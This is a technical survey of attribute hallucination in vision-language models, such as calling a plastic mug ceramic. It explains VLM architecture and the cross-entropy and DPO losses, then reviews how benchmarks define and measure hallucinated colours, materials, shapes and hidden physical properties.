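# Hallucinated physical attributes in vision-language models and training against them with hard-negative preference pairs

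## Vision-language models and preference training

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in response. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about a scene. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a plastic mug on a desk and asks what the mug is made of, and the model answers, "The mug is ceramic." Researchers call this error an attribute hallucination, which is a claim that an object in the image has a property that the image contradicts or does not support. The error is easy to miss because most mugs are ceramic and the rest of the answer is right.

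One remedy is to train the model on pairs of answers, marking "The mug is plastic" as better than "The mug is ceramic." The wrong answer is included because of how a VLM produces text and what its ordinary training rewards.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write as a single formula. An image encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector $P$, which is a small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model $f$ then processes the converted patches together with the question $q$ and gives a probability for an answer $a$:

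$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the question as a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and the square brackets join the two sequences. The language model processes a patch of the mug as one more token in the input. The parts differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a projector of only 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion.

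The language model receives the image in fairly coarse pieces. In the main training runs of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 256 visual tokens, each covering a 14 by 14 pixel square. A mug that fills a tenth of the image would reach the language model as about 25 vectors, which have to preserve any visible difference between plastic and glazed clay. Some designs pass on more visual information. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve both fine and abstract information.

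Some developers instead train the encoder from scratch along with the language model, and others drop it and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Brown and colleagues trained each variant from scratch on the same data with equal computing budgets. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a separately pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, even when the researchers enlarged the language model to replace the missing parameters. Having parameters reserved for vision seems to matter more than whether they were pretrained separately, though these results are averages over 16 benchmarks and do not isolate materials or colours.

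The answer itself emerges one token at a time. If $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ the question and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid x_v, x_t) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x_v, x_t, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. After "The mug is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 to "ceramic" and 0.2 to "plastic". The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "ceramic", that word becomes part of the input for every later token.

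### What next-token training rewards

Training adjusts the parameters so that the answers in a dataset become more probable. The standard loss, cross-entropy, adds up a penalty for each token of the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x_v, x_t, y_{<t})$$

If the reference contains the word "plastic" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. The image enters this formula only as a condition, to the right of the bar, and no term compares the finished answer with the image. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same text-only objective in both of the usual training stages, and Brown and colleagues apply no loss to the visual tokens.

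In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, Xu (2026) argues from the form of the loss that this objective favours text that is statistically consistent with the training data without enforcing agreement with the image. However, the objective does reward using the image indirectly, but only where the image makes the next word easier to predict. For example, when the reference answer says "plastic" and the wording gives no hint of it, a model that uses the image gets a lower loss.

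Few words in a VLM's answer depend heavily on the image. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, computed each token's loss with the real image and with a blurred one, using LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM common in hallucination experiments. The real image lowered the loss by 3.59 for "white" and 6.08 for "black", but by only 0.03 for "a" and 0.01 for "of". Ordinary training gives all of these tokens equal weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, removed the image altogether and found a similar pattern. Most tokens in an answer stayed about as probable as before, and a small share accounted for most of the image's effect. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) reports that, on geometry problems, 3.2% of the reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the measured dependence on the image.

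Lee and Hwang also tested whether equal weighting is harmful. They kept the 70% of training samples in which the image helped most and, within those, applied the loss only to tokens that depended strongly on the image. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the share of hallucinated answers on the MMHal benchmark fell from 71.25% to 62.78%. Training on a random 70% of the samples instead raised it to 74.49%, so the improvement depended on which samples were kept. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are present, barely changed. Equal weighting seems to be part of the problem, but most MMHal answers still contained a hallucination.

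The language model can also answer many questions using only their wording and general knowledge. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, while guessing would score 26.4%. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an answer came from the image.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually train a VLM in stages. The Qwen Team first trained only the projector of Qwen3-VL, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all parts together on roughly two trillion. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers apply the same cross-entropy loss to a smaller collection of questions with good answers. After SFT, the Qwen Team also used reinforcement learning and distillation from stronger models.

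Much of the recipe comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first LLaVA model. They fine-tuned it on 158,000 examples written by a text-only version of GPT-4. GPT-4 received captions and object coordinates but never the images, so any material named in its answers came either from a caption or from a guess about what such objects are usually made of. Newer collections can avoid this weakness. Lee and colleagues had Kimi K3, a model with image input, write the questions and answers directly from the images, although such a model can hallucinate too.

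Even with perfect training answers, SFT can show the model "The mug is plastic" a thousand times without ever marking "The mug is ceramic" as a mistake. Raising the probability of "plastic" lowers the total probability of other words, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss doesn't distinguish false alternatives such as "ceramic" from words that could also be correct, such as "blue". Xu identifies this missing penalty on plausible but false alternatives as the main weakness of SFT against hallucination.

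### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same input, one marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). A rejected answer is a hard negative if it is false but difficult to tell apart from the chosen one, either because the two are very similar or because the model assigns it a high probability. One example is "ceramic" for a plastic mug. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) gives another, "six planes" for a picture of four.

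The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text-only models. It starts from a log-ratio, which records how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer $y$:

$$\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss compares this quantity for the two answers of a pair:

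$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

For a VLM, $x$ is the image and the question together, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected answer. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the product of token probabilities given earlier. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

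Suppose the reference model gives "The mug is plastic" a probability of 0.2 and "The mug is ceramic" 0.6. At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives the plastic answer 0.4 and the ceramic answer 0.3. The ratios are now 2 and one half, respectively, so their logarithms differ by 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), the loss is 0.63.

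The loss would be the same if the plastic answer had stayed at 0.2 while the ceramic one fell to 0.15, or if they had fallen to 0.1 and 0.075, with the remaining probability going to a third answer. DPO raises the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's, compared with the reference model, but it does not guarantee that the true answer becomes more likely.

The formula comes from an older procedure with two steps, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the first step, developers fit a reward model, a function $r(x, y)$ that scores answers, to people's choices between pairs. They assume that the probability of someone preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. In the second step they train the policy to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model:

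$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. This penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

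$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to that answer's reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. It is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer, which had made the solution hard to use.

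Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same input, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability gives the DPO loss. Training then requires neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, because that model is still in the formula.

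The derivation also shows that a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can move a long way before the loss levels off. To bring the preference probability for the mug pair to 0.8, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of 4 if $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about a million if it is 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using language models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as the reinforcement learning it replaced. None of those tasks involved images. DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which describes tastes that differ between people, whereas a mug has one correct material. If the same answer is preferred every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, and it never reaches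 a minimum. How far the policy moves then depends a good deal on when the developers stop training. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis*, training consists of a single pass over 7,000 pairs.

### Which parts the training changes

Preference training rarely updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two much smaller matrices. The layer then computes with $W_0 + BA$. For the language model GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters to as little as 0.01% of the total. Developers can add the correction into $W_0$ after training, so the finished model runs no slower.

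Developers often freeze the image encoder's weights as well, so a given photograph produces the same patch vectors before and after training. *Read Before You Use* (2026) froze both the encoder and the projector of Qwen3-VL and applied LoRA only to the language model, to preserve the pretrained visual representations and reduce the compute needed for training.

Freezing the vision encoder limits what a model can learn from a preference pair. The language model can learn to distinguish a plastic mug from a ceramic one only if their vectors differ enough. Otherwise, the pair can only change which words the model tends to use, for instance by making it call more mugs plastic. Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that frozen vectors can contain more information than a model has learned to use, though how much more varies with the task. They kept the encoder and GLM-5.2 frozen and trained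 only the projector on 1,000 examples of one visual skill at a time. Accuracy at matching the same point across two images rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy at judging which of two surfaces is darker, a skill closer to recognizing physical attributes, rose only from 27.6% to 35.8%.

Some researchers therefore also train the encoder. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis* applies LoRA to all three parts of LLaVA-1.5, with the encoder's learning rate set to one tenth of the rate for the other two.

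## What counts as a hallucinated attribute and how it is measured

Before anyone can mark one answer as worse than another, or count a model's errors, they have to decide which statements about an object are false. A property that the image contradicts or does not support counts as an attribute hallucination only if the object is really in the image and the answer identifies it correctly. Suppose a photograph shows a white plastic mug to the left of a laptop, and the plastic is clearly recognisable. Only one of these five answers is an attribute hallucination:

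| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "A spoon lies next to the mug." | Invented object |
| "The mug is to the right of the laptop." | Misstated relation |
| "The bowl is white." | Misnamed object with the right colour |
| "The mug is ceramic." | Attribute hallucination |
| "The mug is light-coloured." | True, but coarser than "white" |

Researchers define attributes differently. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats an object's state (such as its colour or shape), number and action as attributes. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts only colour and number as attributes and treats size comparisons as relations. A model's "attribute score" on one test is therefore not comparable with its score on another. This report does not count number or action as physical attributes.

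A correct description can be counted as a hallucination if the model and the annotator use different words for the same thing. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose object labels include "dining table" but not coffee tables or side tables. A model that called a coffee table a "table" would have appeared to hallucinate it. They therefore counted an object as present if it appeared in either the labels or human-written captions, and found that using either source alone wrongly flagged some objects as hallucinated. Colour words raise the same problem when an annotator writes "maroon" and the model writes "red".

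An attribute error can also follow from an object error. If a model fails to recognise a bicycle, its answer about the bicycle's colour reveals little about how it judges colours. *FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore arranges its questions in trees and marks every question about an object as wrong if the model is wrong about whether the object is present. This rule can only lower attribute scores, so the gap between its object and attribute scores overstates how much harder attributes are.

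### Contradicted claims and open ones

An image can contradict a claim or show too little to verify it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction for objects in captions, calling hallucinations "intrinsic" if they conflict with the image and "extrinsic" if they cannot be verified from it. The distinction also applies to attributes. If a moulding seam and a scuffed rim show that a mug is plastic, the image contradicts the claim "The mug is ceramic". If the mug is a small white shape in the background, the image doesn't show what it is made of, so the same claim is unsupported even if it is true. Claims about weight and friction often belong in this second group.

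Many tests count only contradicted claims. *SAVAA* (2026), a study of a method for reducing hallucinations, uses GPT-5-mini as a judge. It instructs the judge to mark a colour as hallucinated only if the image contradicts it with high confidence, and a shape or material only if the evidence is unambiguous. This makes the judge's verdicts easier to defend, but a confident guess about the mug in the background is not counted as a hallucination. A rate measured this way is therefore closer to a lower bound on attribute hallucination as defined above.

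Three cases show how the definition works when the answer is less obvious.

"The car looks orange" is a true description of a red car under an orange street lamp, but "the car is orange" is a claim about its paint. If white lane markings in the same picture also look orange, a viewer can tell that the lamp tints everything, so the car's appearance no longer supports the claim that its paint is orange. In a tight crop of the bodywork, a viewer can't tell orange paint from orange light. The question "Is the car orange?" could refer to the car's appearance or its paint, so a fair test has to specify which.

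Describing a steel object as "metal" is not a hallucination, because all steel is metal, though the word is less informative. But "steel" is unsupported for a grey metal railing that could just as well be aluminium. To allow for coarser words, Qiu and colleagues have a language model keep two lists, one of features that match the annotation and one of broader conceptual matches.

Tests that treat materials as mutually exclusive can go wrong. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) includes an exchange about a fence annotated as both "iron" and "metal". Asked whether the fence is iron, the model answers no, because it is metal. The scoring marks this as an error, and the model's reasoning is bad, since iron is a metal. But a photograph probably cannot show that a painted fence is iron and not steel, so the label itself may be an unsupported claim.

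If a laminate tabletop is printed with wood grain and a chipped edge exposes the printed layer, the image contradicts "solid wood". If no edge is visible, the image supports "has a wood-grain pattern" but doesn't show what the material is. By this standard, hardly any table could be verified as wooden, so a workable rule is that the visible evidence has to favour the claim over its likely alternatives, without relying on what is usual for such objects. Pores, knots that continue around a corner or a worn patch would be enough. Human annotators will often write "wood" without such evidence, and the reference answer then contains the same kind of guess that the test is meant to catch.

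### Yes/no probes

In a yes/no probe, a model answers a question such as "Is the mug ceramic?" and its reply is checked against an annotation. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) popularized the format with POPE, a test for object hallucination introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked a model six questions about each of 500 images, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear together with the objects shown. When they used the last method, the first LLaVA model answered "yes" to 99.1% of all questions. It confirmed nearly every object that was present, but its accuracy was 50.8%.

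A model that nearly always agrees is easy to spot, because its accuracy is close to chance. Milder shifts are harder to see. Three figures are needed, where a true positive (TP) is a correct "yes", a false positive (FP) a wrong "yes", a true negative (TN) a correct "no", and $N$ the number of questions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{share of "yes"} = \frac{TP + FP}{N}$$

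Suppose a test has 500 questions about true attributes and 500 about false ones. The first column below describes a model before further training, and the other two describe possible results of that training.

| | Before | After, agrees more | After, denies more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True attribute, model says "yes" | 400 | 475 | 325 |
| True attribute, model says "no" | 100 | 25 | 175 |
| False attribute, model says "yes" | 100 | 175 | 25 |
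| False attribute, model says "no" | 400 | 325 | 475 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of "yes" | 50% | 65% | 35% |

In the middle column, the model accepts 75 more false attributes and 75 more true ones, so its accuracy stays the same. In the last column, the false-positive rate is very low, but the model now denies more than a third of the attributes that objects really have. Neither change makes the model better at telling true attributes from false ones.

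When exactly half of the questions have the answer "yes", the three figures are linked:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \text{share of "yes"} - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This lets readers recover the false-positive rate from older papers that left it out, but it does not work for unbalanced tests. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) uses 2,417 questions about materials, and the correct answer to 1,448 of them is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would reach 60% accuracy. The study uses the false-positive rate as its main measure because it isolates wrong "yes" answers, the errors that matter for hallucination. It also reports accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

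### What the attribute probes found

On AMBER, models with similar accuracy can hallucinate attributes at very different rates. Its 7,628 attribute questions include some of the form "Is the {object} {state} in this image?", with true and false states. Wang and colleagues computed recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", so the false-positive rate, the share of false states a model accepts, is 100% minus that recall. On questions about state, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, two open models from 2023, had accuracies of 76.0% and 75.2% but false-positive rates of 18.6% and 40.6%. GPT-4V, then the strongest model available, accepted only 11.1% of the false states, but its accuracy was only 76.5% because it also denied many true ones.

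H-POPE extended POPE's questions to colour, material and shape. Pham and Schott tested three open 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that they hallucinate more on attributes than on objects. With randomly chosen false attributes, InstructBLIP's accuracy was 85.8% on objects and 72.2% on attributes, but its share of "yes" answers also fell, from 55% to 37%. The formula above then gives false-positive rates of about 19% for objects and 15% for attributes. InstructBLIP's accuracy was lower on attributes because it denied about 41% of the true ones, which is a failure of recognition or confidence, not hallucination in the usual sense. LLaVA's false-positive rate was slightly higher on attributes, at roughly 34% against 31% on objects.

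Pham and Schott's more lasting contribution is to take false attributes from other objects in the same picture, for instance asking whether a road sign was green when the green thing was a tree. This raised InstructBLIP's implied false-positive rate on attributes from 15% to about 25%. A model can evidently detect something green in the image and attach the colour to the wrong object, an error that tests using random false attributes would mostly miss.

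Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Token Commits*, introduced the newest of these tests, DynaHall. Its false statements are minimal edits of true ones. For attributes, they replaced an annotated colour, material or shape with another of the same kind and left the rest of the question alone. DynaHall has 8,000 questions, of which 2,000 concern attributes, half of them true. Wang and colleagues built it mainly for diffusion VLMs, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in the words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They give separate attribute results for two of these models:

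| Model | Attribute | Accuracy | False-positive rate | True attributes denied |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMaDA-Base | Colour | 72.2% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| MMaDA-Base | Material | 65.0% | 9.0% | 61.0% |
| MMaDA-Base | Shape | 60.3% | 30.5% | 49.0% |
| Dimple-7B | Colour | 85.8% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Dimple-7B | Material | 86.5% | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| Dimple-7B | Shape | 77.5% | 14.5% | 30.5% |

Both models accepted false shapes most often and false materials least often. Wang and colleagues describe shape questions as pushing models towards agreement and material questions as pushing them towards denial. The description of shape questions holds only relative to the other attributes, since both models denied true shapes more often than they accepted false ones. The low rates for material are less reassuring than they look, because MMaDA-Base rejected 61% of the true materials as well as 91% of the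 false ones.

Label errors limit how small a rate such a test can measure. Three graduate students checked a sample of 820 DynaHall items, drawn from every task, and confirmed 97.9% of the labels and flagged 0.5% as ambiguous. About 2% of the labels may be wrong or doubtful. That hardly matters for a false-positive rate of 30%, but it is as large as Dimple's false-positive rate for materials.

Changing one word in a description can imply a large visual difference. Few viewers would confuse the materials if "wooden" were replaced with "glass", for example. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small conventional VLM that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, scored almost perfectly on DynaHall's attribute questions. Replacing "plastic" with "ceramic" would probably be a harder test.

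### Free descriptions

Probes supply the attribute and ask the model to accept or reject it. People more often ask for a description, in which the model chooses what to mention. The oldest measure for this case is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, which has one version for objects and one for sentences:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

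CHAIR ignores attributes, so "a ceramic mug" counts as correct if the image contains a mug of any material. Its scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced a request for "a short caption" with one for "a brief description", the share of LLaVA's captions that contained a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, because the captions were longer and had more opportunities for error.

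The simplest way to improve such a score is to say less. For this reason, newer measures pair false mentions with coverage, the share of the image's known facts that a description includes. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, start from long descriptions written by people and split them into checklists of single facts. A language model reads the VLM's description and marks each fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned. If $n_c$, $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the three counts, then

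$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_c + n_w}{n_c + n_w + n_m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

Given a checklist of 20 facts, a cautious description might mention 10 and get 9 right, for 50% coverage and 90% precision. A fuller description might mention 16 and get 12 right, for 80% coverage and 75% precision. The fuller one contains three more true facts but four false ones instead of one, and which is better depends on what the reader needs. Across the models Liu and colleagues tested, higher coverage did not reliably come with either higher or lower precision.

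In these formulas, coverage counts wrong mentions, so a model that calls the plastic mug ceramic gets credit for addressing its material. Precision covers only facts on the checklist, so if the checklist has no entry for the mug's material, the model can write anything about it without penalty. VALOR-EVAL instead extracts the features that the model mentioned and matches them against the annotations, but it has only 61 attribute images. Wang and colleagues left attributes out of AMBER's scoring of descriptions because they could not guarantee that models would describe them.

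### Results for frontier models

Most attribute-level evidence comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from 2023. Two studies from 2026 include much stronger models.

*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to describe 346 images in detail. A separate language model then used each description, without seeing the image, to answer multiple-choice questions about the scene, or replied that the description did not contain the answer. When it chose an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for nearly every model's descriptions. Coverage differed far more, at 36.4% for GPT-4o, 50.5% for GPT-5.5, 58.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because Gemini's descriptions covered so much, they also led to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. Gemini's lead calls for some caution because the same model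 also annotated the images and wrote some of the questions.

Attributes, counting and camera angle were the three weakest categories for all models. But the ranking counts a missing fact the same as a wrong one, so it doesn't show whether a model misdescribes materials or leaves them out.

In *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring hallucination itself. They generated 100 pairs of images. In each pair, one image shows an object with a normal colour, material, temperature or state, and the other shows an abnormal one, such as a blue banana or transparent wood. They asked the same question about both images. In the multiple-choice version, one of the four options is correct for the abnormal image and another is the common-sense answer.

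| Model | Normal attribute | Abnormal attribute | Errors on abnormal images that follow common sense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 58% | 88% |

GPT-5.4 chose the wrong attribute for 42 of the 100 abnormal pictures, and in 37 of those cases it chose the usual attribute. It got 97 of the normal pictures right, so it could evidently handle the questions. It did better on yes/no questions about the same abnormal pictures, scoring 68%, so offering the usual answer as an option seems to make the error more likely.

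These figures are weak evidence of how often such models misdescribe ordinary photographs, in which most bananas are yellow and the usual answer is correct. Some of the questions also can't be settled from a picture. One asks whether a piece of foam is "light and airy" or "dense and heavy". A model has to infer the answer from the foam's texture or from how it deforms what is under it.

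## Which physical properties an image can show

A photograph of a piece of foam shows its colour but not its density, since pieces that look identical can differ in density. Whether an answer is grounded (supported by what the image shows) therefore depends partly on which property it describes.

| Status | Properties | What a photograph offers | What can change the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Colour, shape | The property itself | Tinted light, or another object in the way |
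| Inferable | Material, wetness, fragility | Evidence such as grain, gloss, droplets or thin walls | A coating that imitates another material, or low resolution |
| Hidden | Mass, friction, temperature, contents of a closed box | Clues about what is likely | A scale's display, frost, or a transparent lid |

Whether an image shows a physical property depends on the particular picture. For example, a picture shows a box's weight if the box is on a kitchen scale with a legible display, but doesn't show a mug's colour if the mug is in deep shadow.

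An image can show some differences in size but not others. A photograph can show that one mug is twice as tall as the mug beside it, but a small box nearby and a large one far away can fill the same area. Current models struggle even with visible proportions. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on real and AI-generated videos. The models had to choose the size ratio between two objects, written as a fraction such as 1/3, and their accuracy ranged from 18% to 43%. GPT-5.2 did best, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 35%, but the test had only 60 questions, so the gap was five answers.

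Material is the clearest example of a property that can be inferred from an image with some risk of error. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) rendered objects in 135 materials, changed either the shape or the lighting, and asked people and models which of two candidates had the same material as a reference object. People were right 80.2% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 77.0%, while LLaVA-1.6 was at chance. Qwen did slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape did (74.1% against 83.1%). The test favours difficult comparisons, and many of its materials differ only in how rough or metallic they are, so the results are weak evidence about how hard it is to tell plastic from ceramic in an ordinary photograph. But people got about one comparison in five wrong, so at least some of the difficulty comes from the images themselves.

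Appearance can narrow down a hidden property without fully determining it. In *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to find the empty can among four soda cans. Two were sealed, so they were unlikely to be empty. The other two were open and had straws in them, and the robot had to lift them to tell the empty one, which weighed about 15 g, from the one holding 208 g of coins. In a similar task with avocados, the robot could rule out the green ones by sight but had to squeeze the two dark ones. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for stacking stones, whose friction and mass distribution become apparent only on contact.

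### How good the guesses are

Models can still guess a hidden property such as mass. According to the survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), they typically estimate it from visible size, from what is usual for that kind of object, and from learned links between appearance and weight. People do much the same. *Human Visual Understanding for Cognition and Manipulation* (2019), a primer for roboticists, describes experiments with objects whose surface showed a different material from the interior. Participants misjudged the weight and lifted with the wrong force. They corrected the force after a couple more lifts, but still misjudged the weight when asked.

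For everyday objects, the guesses of a strong model are fairly good. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 objects from all sides and recorded their masses, which had a median of 80 g. They scored each estimate $\hat{m}$ of a true mass $m$ by the ratio of the smaller number to the larger:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{\hat{m}},\ \frac{\hat{m}}{m}\right)$$

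Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778, which is the score for guessing 78 g or 129 g when an object weighs 100 g. Visual aids raised the average to between 0.789 and 0.806. One aid was a cross-section of the object, drawn by an image generator that had no more access to the interior than Gemini did. The drawing presumably helped Gemini make better use of what it had already learned about such objects. It also introduced errors, because the generator sometimes drew things that did not exist.

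Lin and colleagues tested mass estimation on five objects weighing between 13 g and 963 g. They gave a VLM the image alone or with the object's name, the torque readings from the robot's joints while it held the object, or both. For comparison, they calculated the mass from the torques with a physics formula.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---:|
| VLM, image | 151.5 g |
| VLM, image and torque | 193.0 g |
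| VLM, image and name | 217.4 g |
| VLM, image, torque and name | 134.5 g |
| Formula applied to torque | 38.1 g |

None of the inputs added to the image significantly improved the VLM's mass estimates. The torque readings contain information about the mass, since the formula recovers it to within about 38 g on average by comparing the readings with and without the object and correcting for the position of the arm. Lin and colleagues conclude that the VLM had trouble turning a physical measurement into a quantity. The object's name indicates only what such an object usually weighs, which doesn't help with an empty can, and the VLM substantially overestimated the can's mass.

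The test used only five objects, and the errors varied widely (the standard deviation for the image alone was 182.5 g), so it is weak evidence that extra information never helps. It also doesn't contradict the better result in *PhysQuantAgent*, because an error of 150 g is modest for a 963 g object but enormous for a 13 g one, and an empty can's appearance doesn't reveal its weight. The two studies suggest that estimates from appearance work for typical objects and fail for those that differ from their type in a way the camera can't capture.

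### Training on human judgements

*Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early attempt to teach a VLM such properties. It introduced PhysObjects, a dataset built from pictures of household objects, with 39,600 labels from crowd workers and 417,000 automatic ones. The labels cover mass, fragility, material, contents and several other properties. For mass and fragility, the workers compared two objects and chose the heavier or more fragile one. The dataset omits friction because it is difficult to estimate without touching the object.

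They fine-tuned InstructBLIP on these labels. For comparison, they gave a text-only language model the name of each object's category and no picture.

| Property | Category name only | InstructBLIP before | InstructBLIP after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Fragility | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Material | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Contents | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |

Training helped on all four properties. But for mass, the trained VLM was less than seven points ahead of a model that never saw the objects. Much of its accuracy therefore depended on knowing what such objects usually weigh. These percentages also measure agreement with workers who judged the objects from pictures. The workers were unanimous on only 59% of the mass comparisons and 53% of the fragility comparisons.

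Training on some of the labels would encourage the errors that preference training is meant to remove. Gao and colleagues asked the workers to try to answer even if they might be wrong, and removed comparisons marked "unclear" from the training data. The training data therefore had no comparisons in which the right response was that the pictures don't show enough. Many automatic labels came from the object's category alone. Every wine glass was labelled as glass, so the label would be wrong for a plastic one. The researchers had also labelled all keys as metal until they noticed exceptions.

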